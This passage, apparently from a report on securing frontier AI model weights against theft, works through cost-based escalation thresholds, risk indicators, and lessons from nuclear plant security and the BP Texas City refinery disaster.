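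For a frontier developer, it probably matters more at present that old baselines have gone out of date. Models have gone from never taking over AISI's hardest network to doing so every time, while criminals' AI tools remain noisy and give them few of a state's other advantages. This could change quickly if criminals learn to stay hidden, because their attacks would then test the developer's ability to detect a quiet theft.

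### Data that would show which effect is larger

The most direct test would compare two teams of attackers, each with and without AI. One team would have a criminal gang's budget and deadline. The other would have zero-days, an insider's login and permission to enter buildings. Both would try to reach the weight stores of the same group of companies. Suppose that without AI the criminal-style team reached 5 of 50 stores and the state-style team reached 30. If AI raised the results to 25 and 32, the gap would narrow from 25 stores to seven, and a company's success against criminals would be much stronger evidence that it could resist states. If AI raised them to 25 and 48, both teams would be more dangerous, but the gap would still be 23 stores.

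Comparing the exercise results with the companies' routine scores would also test whether those scores predict resistance to the state-style team. If companies with good patching and login figures held out longer, and the relationship grew stronger each year, the metrics would be becoming more useful. If the team breached even the best-scoring companies more often each year, good scores would be becoming less reliable evidence of resistance.

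A company could measure how much protection its defences lose as AI agents improve by keeping an unchanged copy of its network and having each new generation of agents attack it. The test would need a security team that watches for intruders and stops those it finds, which AISI's December test lacked. The company could then compare, from one generation to the next, the share of agents that copy a dummy file the size of the model weights without anyone noticing.

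Investigators could check whether criminal and state methods are converging in real attacks by publishing how attackers got in, separately for criminal and state cases, and the time between a state's first known use of a flaw and a criminal's. If that time shrank from a year to a month, a company's recent criminal cases would be a more up-to-date sample of state methods. These records would still omit undiscovered operations, so a growing overlap might mean only that investigators find the states that behave like criminals.

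## How can escalation thresholds be set for an attacker who is rarely seen?

A company can base an escalation threshold for state attackers on what a response costs and how much loss it would avert. It can also tie the threshold to conditions it can observe, such as a new model that is much more capable than the last. The usual method of setting thresholds from past incidents doesn't work here because the company knows of too few incidents involving state attackers.

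### Too few incidents to fit a limit

If a security team normally finds between 20 and 40 malware infections a month, a month with 60 is unusual enough to investigate. To set a limit for state intrusions in the same way, the team would need a history of them, and it may know of none. If it set the limit at one known theft, it would escalate only after losing the weights.

A handful of known cases wouldn't help much to set a threshold. Suppose a company discovers one serious state intrusion every five years on average. At that rate, it would discover four or more in five years only about 2% of the time, so four would be a reasonable sign that intrusions had become more common. But if the rate had doubled, the company would still have only a 14% chance of discovering four or more.

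Oil refineries have the same problem, even with much better data. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, hired a statistician to study how well companies could track serious releases of dangerous material. *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012) reports that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have an estimated one or two of the most serious releases a year. At many sites, the yearly rate would have to at least double before anyone could reliably detect a change. About 80% of US refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees, so most would have even fewer releases to count.

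### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the chance that an intrusion is under way, C the cost of responding, and L the loss that the response would avert if there is an intrusion. The company pays C whether or not it finds anyone. On average, the response averts a loss of pL, so it is worth making when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when:

p > C / L

Setting this threshold doesn't require data on past incidents. If a response costs $10 million and would avert a loss of $1 billion, the company should respond whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 1%. Close to the threshold, about 99 of every 100 responses will find no intruder, but the policy will still pay for itself.

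In an invented example, a state intrusion is under way at a developer in 2% of quarters. The developer has a warning signal, perhaps an unusual pattern of access to the stored model weights, that fires in 30% of quarters with an intrusion and 5% of quarters without one.

Over 1,000 quarters, the signal would fire in six of the 20 quarters with an intrusion and in 49 of the 980 without one. The chance of an intrusion in a quarter when the signal fires is therefore 6 in 55, or 11%. The other 945 quarters are quiet, but 14 of them contain an intrusion, so the chance in a quiet quarter is still 1.5%.

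Both figures are above the 1% threshold, so the company should respond whether or not it sees the signal, even though an intrusion is more than seven times as likely when it does. Responding every quarter costs $10 million and averts $20 million in losses, while waiting for the signal costs an average of $0.55 million a quarter and averts $6 million. Waiting therefore gains about $4.5 million less per quarter and leaves 14 of the 20 intrusions without a response, although it returns much more per dollar spent.

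A response worth making every quarter should become standing protection, such as continuous log searches, a shorter access list and a strict limit on outgoing data. Suppose these measures cut intrusions from 2% of quarters to 0.5%. The chance of an intrusion would then be 2.9% after a signal and 0.4% after a quiet quarter. The 1% threshold falls between the two, so the company can sensibly wait for a signal before making the $10 million response.

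If preventing an intrusion also saves $1 billion, this combination gains about $16 million a quarter before the cost of the standing measures, compared with $10 million for responding every quarter. The measures are the better choice if they cost less than about $6 million a quarter. The calculation assumes that the signal works equally well against the intruders who remain. They would probably be more skilled than average, so the benefit of waiting for a signal is likely smaller.

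### How much depends on the inputs

Small changes to the example can reverse the decision.

| Change to the example | Chance after a signal | Chance after a quiet quarter | Threshold | When to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.5% | 1% | Every quarter |
| Intrusions in 0.5% of quarters | 2.9% | 0.4% | 1% | After a signal |
| Intrusions in 0.1% of quarters | 0.6% | 0.07% | 1% | Never |
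| Signal fires in 90% of intrusions | 27% | 0.2% | 1% | After a signal |
| Response costs $50 million | 11% | 1.5% | 5% | After a signal |
| Response averts $50 million | 11% | 1.5% | 20% | Never |

With the original costs and signal, the company should respond every quarter if intrusions occur in more than about 1.35% of quarters. Between 0.17% and 1.35%, it should respond only after a signal, and below 0.17% it shouldn't respond at all. Nobody can tell a 1.3% chance of a state intrusion from a 2% chance, so the case for responding every quarter is weaker than the calculation makes it seem.

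The loss averted is just as uncertain. A response helps only if it finds the intruder before the weights are copied, which can take just hours over a fast connection. If the company finds half of the intruders, and half of those have already taken the weights, the response averts an expected $250 million of a $1 billion loss. The threshold rises to 4%, and the response is no longer justified after a quiet quarter. Standing protection has an advantage because it is already in place when the copying begins.

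The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose $200 million of the $1 billion would fall on the company and the rest on other people, for example through attacks the thief carries out with the stolen model. A company that counted only its own share would set the threshold at 5% instead of 1%. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to decide how much risk is tolerable. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that regulators should do so through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, and that developers should state their own tolerance openly until then.

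### Conditions that trigger a response

A company that never sees the attacker can still observe some conditions that change the chance of a theft or the damage it would do. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, propose setting thresholds on such conditions. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a maximum probability of a given amount of harm per year. It then pairs each threshold for a key risk indicator with one for a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

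In a fictional example, the risk threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. A developer whose model reaches it must maintain SL3 security (the control threshold) to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% (the risk tolerance). If the developer can't meet the control threshold, it must halt development until it can. Any two of these three values determine the third, so a developer with weaker security has to accept either more risk or a less capable model.

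This scheme suits a hidden attacker because the developer measures its own model and can act before any theft. Campos and colleagues also want developers to predict during planning which thresholds a model will reach, since strong protection takes a long time to build. The control threshold is the weak point. They recommend outside audits of a developer's security level, but an auditor can much more easily confirm that SL5 measures are in place than that they would stop an OC5 attacker. They also acknowledge that it is still hard to quantify how a model's abilities translate into risk.

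The framework also includes external indicators, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. The following table lists invented triggers that a developer could adopt for weight theft.

| Condition | Who must know | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts show that the next model will pass a preset capability level | Chief executive and board, before training starts | Stronger protection is ready before training ends, or training stops |
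| A control on a path to the weights has failed and nobody has fixed it | Head of security at once; chief executive after 72 hours | The team closes that path until the control works |
| A government agency warns that a state is targeting the company | Head of security and chief executive, the same day | The team searches the weight store's logs within a week and halves the access list for 90 days |
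| A supplier or another AI developer discovers a state intrusion | Head of security, the same day | The team cuts shared connections, replaces shared credentials and looks for the same traces |
| An AI model completes a test attack that earlier models failed | Head of security and the executive responsible for the weights, within a week | Testers repeat the company's attack exercises with the new tools within 30 days |

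A more capable model lowers the threshold even if attackers do nothing new. Suppose the developer has cut intrusions to 0.5% of quarters, so that it needs to respond only after a signal. If a new model raises the loss that a response would avert from $1 billion to $4 billion, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.25%. A quarter without a signal still has a 0.4% chance of an intrusion, which is again above the threshold, so the developer has to strengthen its standing protection or go back to responding every quarter.

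The failed control needs a deadline because a repair team can always give a reason to take one more day. The company can also set deadlines for missing SL5 controls, though the deadline may be years away if a control requires a new building.

A government warning mainly changes p. If an agency is ten times as likely to issue a specific warning when an intrusion is under way as when there is none, the warning raises p from 2% to 17%. A general warning to the whole industry should raise p much less. The agency may also classify the details, so the company needs staff with security clearances before the warning arrives.

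An intrusion at a supplier or competitor is relevant because states often use the same access or tools against several victims. The company will learn of it in time only if the other firm tells it, so it should put a notification deadline in its supplier contracts and agree on one with other developers. The trigger for new attack tools would have been met this month, when AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a test network that an earlier model had never managed to take over.

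Each response should also have an end date or a condition for lifting it, because otherwise temporary restrictions accumulate until engineers find ways around them. A state may attack even when none of the five conditions has changed, so a developer still needs protection that is always in place.

### Nuclear plants and a defined attacker

American nuclear power plants must protect themselves against an attacker that the government defines in advance, called the design basis threat. *Purpose and scope*, a section of the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR, currently describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an insider. They may attack from several directions, use vehicle bombs on land or water, and launch a cyber attack.

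A nuclear plant has to be ready for these attackers even if nobody has ever attacked it, and its own incident count plays no part in defining them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has conducted threat reviews with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979. It keeps details such as specific weapons in restricted documents, which it can update without changing the regulation.

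An AI developer could write a similar definition. The definition might describe an attacker with a working zero-day for any internet-facing machine, one recruited engineer, control of one supplier and two years to work. Testers with those advantages could try to reach the weights, and the developer would escalate if they succeeded.

In NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which explains the rule, the Commission agreed that it could not legally consider economic factors when deciding what level of protection is adequate. The cost-based threshold, by contrast, lets a company decline any response that is expensive enough. A developer could combine the two approaches by treating protection against its defined attacker as a minimum and using costs to decide what to do beyond that.

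The NRC tests plants with mock attacks, usually every three years. Its inspectors study the site and develop attack scenarios with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attack force with simulated weapons then tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. A second guard force plays the defenders while the regular guards keep protecting the plant.

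In 2025, guards were effective in 30 of 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two, according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The NRC classified every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 as Green, the lowest of its four levels of significance, which requires no further regulatory action once the plant has corrected the problem. That may be reasonable for a test intended to find weaknesses, but if testers copy a dummy set of weights, the developer should want its chief executive to know the same day.

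The NRC has only one numerical security indicator for power plants, the availability of their intrusion detection systems, and otherwise relies on inspections. Of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, 41 concerned cybersecurity. Experience with guards and fences therefore doesn't seem to transfer easily to computers, though the NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature.

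The nuclear comparison fails for state attackers, the ones a frontier developer most needs to consider. NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts plants from providing specific protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC adopted this rule amid concern that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. The design basis threat is instead the largest force the NRC thinks private guards can reasonably be expected to defend against, whatever the attackers' nationality.

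On the same principle, a design basis threat for AI developers might stop well short of OC5, since a private company can hardly match an operation with 1,000 experts and a billion dollars. Someone would still have to defend against attackers above that level. A country's armed forces can defend a power station against a foreign assault, but they don't protect a company's servers from foreign hackers.

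Nuclear regulation at least makes such gaps explicit. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the 2007 rule covered attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air. When the Commission proposed the rule, it considered stronger airport and airline security the best protection against air attacks. A developer that excludes OC5 could likewise name whoever it expects to provide the missing protection.

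Theft is also easier to notice at a nuclear site. Facilities that handle weapons-usable uranium keep accounts of their material, so a theft can show up as a shortfall. A developer whose model weights were stolen would still have all its files, because the thief would have taken a copy.

### Refineries and the wrong safety figures

In March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries.

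The Baker Panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to measure process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, so BP's improving rates gave its managers false confidence about the risk of a major accident. The managers also had a financial reason to watch those rates, because bonus schemes at the refineries used mainly personal safety measures before 2006, according to a passage of the panel's report quoted in The Independent.

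Phishing-test failures and the theft of model weights are both security problems, just as sprained ankles and explosions are both safety problems. A company can get steadily better at preventing the minor problem while the risk of the major one grows. The panel also warned that a long period without a major accident isn't reliable evidence that a refinery is safe, and can make people complacent.

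Better figures alone might not have helped BP. It already tracked some figures relevant to process safety, but the panel concluded that the company apparently didn't understand or accept what they showed about the risk of a major accident. A developer that starts measuring access to its weights could make the same mistake if no one has to act on the results.

The CSB responded to Texas City by asking for a standard set of process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published one in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754). RP 754 sorts events into four tiers. *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (Keim, 2012) describes the tiers with examples. The right-hand column of the table adds an invented equivalent for model weights.

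| Tier | At a refinery | Possible equivalent for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of material with serious consequences | Someone copies the weights out |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | An intruder reaches the weight store but copies nothing |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, such as a process going beyond its safe operating limits | A transfer hits the limit on outgoing data, or someone opens a decoy file |
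| 4 | Weak upkeep, such as late checks on critical equipment | Late access reviews, missing logs or planted thefts that the team failed to notice |

The lower tiers contain enough events to set a threshold. If a developer averages 12 Tier 3 events a quarter, it would see 19 or more in a quarter by chance less than 5% of the time. If the average doubled, the developer would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least 19 in the next quarter. The company that discovers one state intrusion every five years, by comparison, has a 14% chance of noticing a doubling in five years.

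The definitions of events that trigger escalation should include attempts that a control blocked. Gomez criticised RP 754 for leaving out some releases in which the controls had "functioned as designed". A developer might similarly ignore a transfer that its data limit had blocked. Somebody would still have tried to move a very large file out of the weight store, and the company should find out who and why.

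In its fourth edition, published in August, API (2026) regards Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use, because they are specific to each facility. Gomez had objected in 2012 that nobody could compare the lower tiers between sites without standard definitions. AI developers would have this problem too, because an outsider couldn't tell whether one company's 10 Tier 3 events were worse than another's 30.

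There was also a dispute over who should write the definitions. The United Steelworkers union left the drafting committee in 2009 in protest at what it saw as unbalanced membership. The CSB eventually accepted the standard, but noted in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) that the committee still lacked regulators, community leaders and environmental groups. If AI developers alone define their warning events, they may be tempted to leave out embarrassing ones.

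Unlike flammable vapour at a refinery, a spy tries to avoid detection, so a fall in Tier 3 events at an AI developer could mean either that security has improved or that an intruder has become harder to detect. Most Tier 3 events would probably come from staff mistakes and criminals, so the count would have the same problem as routine metrics and mostly reflect ordinary threats. A high count is a good reason to escalate, but a low count is weak evidence that no state attacker is inside.

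Refineries can also pool their data. In 2011, 21 companies reported their serious releases to the API, and their 82 refineries made up 91% of US refining capacity. With enough years of such data, researchers could test whether sites with many warning events later have more serious accidents. Frontier developers can't easily run the same test because there are only a few of them and a successful theft might never enter their records.

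### False alarms

In the original example, 49 of every 55 signals are false alarms. A real company would watch more than one signal, and if ten independent signals each fire in 5% of quarters without an intrusion, the chance of at least one false alarm in such a quarter is 40%. Staff who investigate and find nothing several times a year may start to dismiss the signals, and an attacker could set some off to encourage this.

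The best remedy is to match the cost of each step to the strength of the evidence. Suppose taking the model offline for a full search would cost $150 million and avert the same $1 billion loss. The search is justified only if the chance of an intrusion is at least 15%, so a signal that raises the chance to 11% isn't enough. The company could first spend $500,000 on an investigation that identifies 80% of real intrusions and wrongly reports one in 10% of other cases.

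If the investigation reports an intrusion, the chance rises to 49%, and the company should take the model offline. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 2.6%, which is too low to justify going offline but high enough to justify the $10 million response. Executives are more likely to accept frequent false alarms if most of them cost $500,000 rather than $150 million.

### Invented probabilities

The 2% in the example is made up, and any figure a real company used would be partly made up too. Campos and colleagues suggest structured expert surveys, but experts on state attackers disagree widely and rarely find out whether they were right.

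However, a company that refuses to give a number still makes the judgement. If it declines to spend $10 million on a response that would avert a $1 billion loss, it is acting as if the chance of an intrusion were below 1%. Writing the figure down lets others challenge it. Experts don't have to agree on an exact figure. If one says 2% and another says 6%, both estimates are above 1.35%, so both support responding every quarter.

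When the experts disagree about the decision itself, the company can compare the costs of being wrong. If the true rate is 0.5%, responding every quarter costs about $6 million a quarter more than waiting for a signal. If the true rate is 5%, waiting for a signal costs about $26 million a quarter more than responding every quarter. When the experts are split between those two rates, this favours responding every quarter unless the company is at least four times as confident in the lower rate.

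Vague wording is a bigger problem than false precision in developers' published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A board can't tell when a risk has become "severe" until someone defines the word, whereas it can at least debate whether a threshold of 2% should be 1%.

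The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on SaferAI's own framework and scored written commitments, not practice, so a low score doesn't prove that a company manages its risks badly. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies could close much of the gap themselves.

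### Limits that move when a company reaches them

A company under commercial pressure may loosen a limit just before it takes effect. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

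The law currently adds little pressure. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, which is small compared with the cost of a $150 million shutdown. The law may even encourage vague thresholds, because a commitment to "consider" something is hard to violate.

Tests can also become easier, even under a regulator. In 2014 the NRC cut the number of mock attacks it leads per inspection from three to two, and the Commission's April 2026 decision specifies one (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will phase out the drills it leads by 2028. Plants will then run their own exercises while the NRC observes.

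In its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, the NRC says the wider overhaul is based on 25 years of experience and expects it to take about half the resources. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. His concern about conflicts of interest is serious, because a plant that plans its own test can avoid its weakest point. The Commission has told its staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but easier tests could hide a decline.

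An AI developer that grades its own attack exercises has the same conflict. Campos and colleagues propose dividing the work among three roles: a named senior manager owns each risk and makes the decisions, a chief risk officer who owns none of the risks challenges those decisions, and internal auditors report to the board. Few companies had documented such a division by late 2025. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of twelve companies, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the companies scored 0% on internal audit.

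Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a limit, for example when a signal fires too often. A developer could let its security team tighten limits immediately but require board approval, a published reason and a 90-day wait before any loosening takes effect. Managers then couldn't waive a limit in the week they reached it. If the limit was too strict, the company in the example would pay for about one unnecessary $10 million response before the new limit applied.
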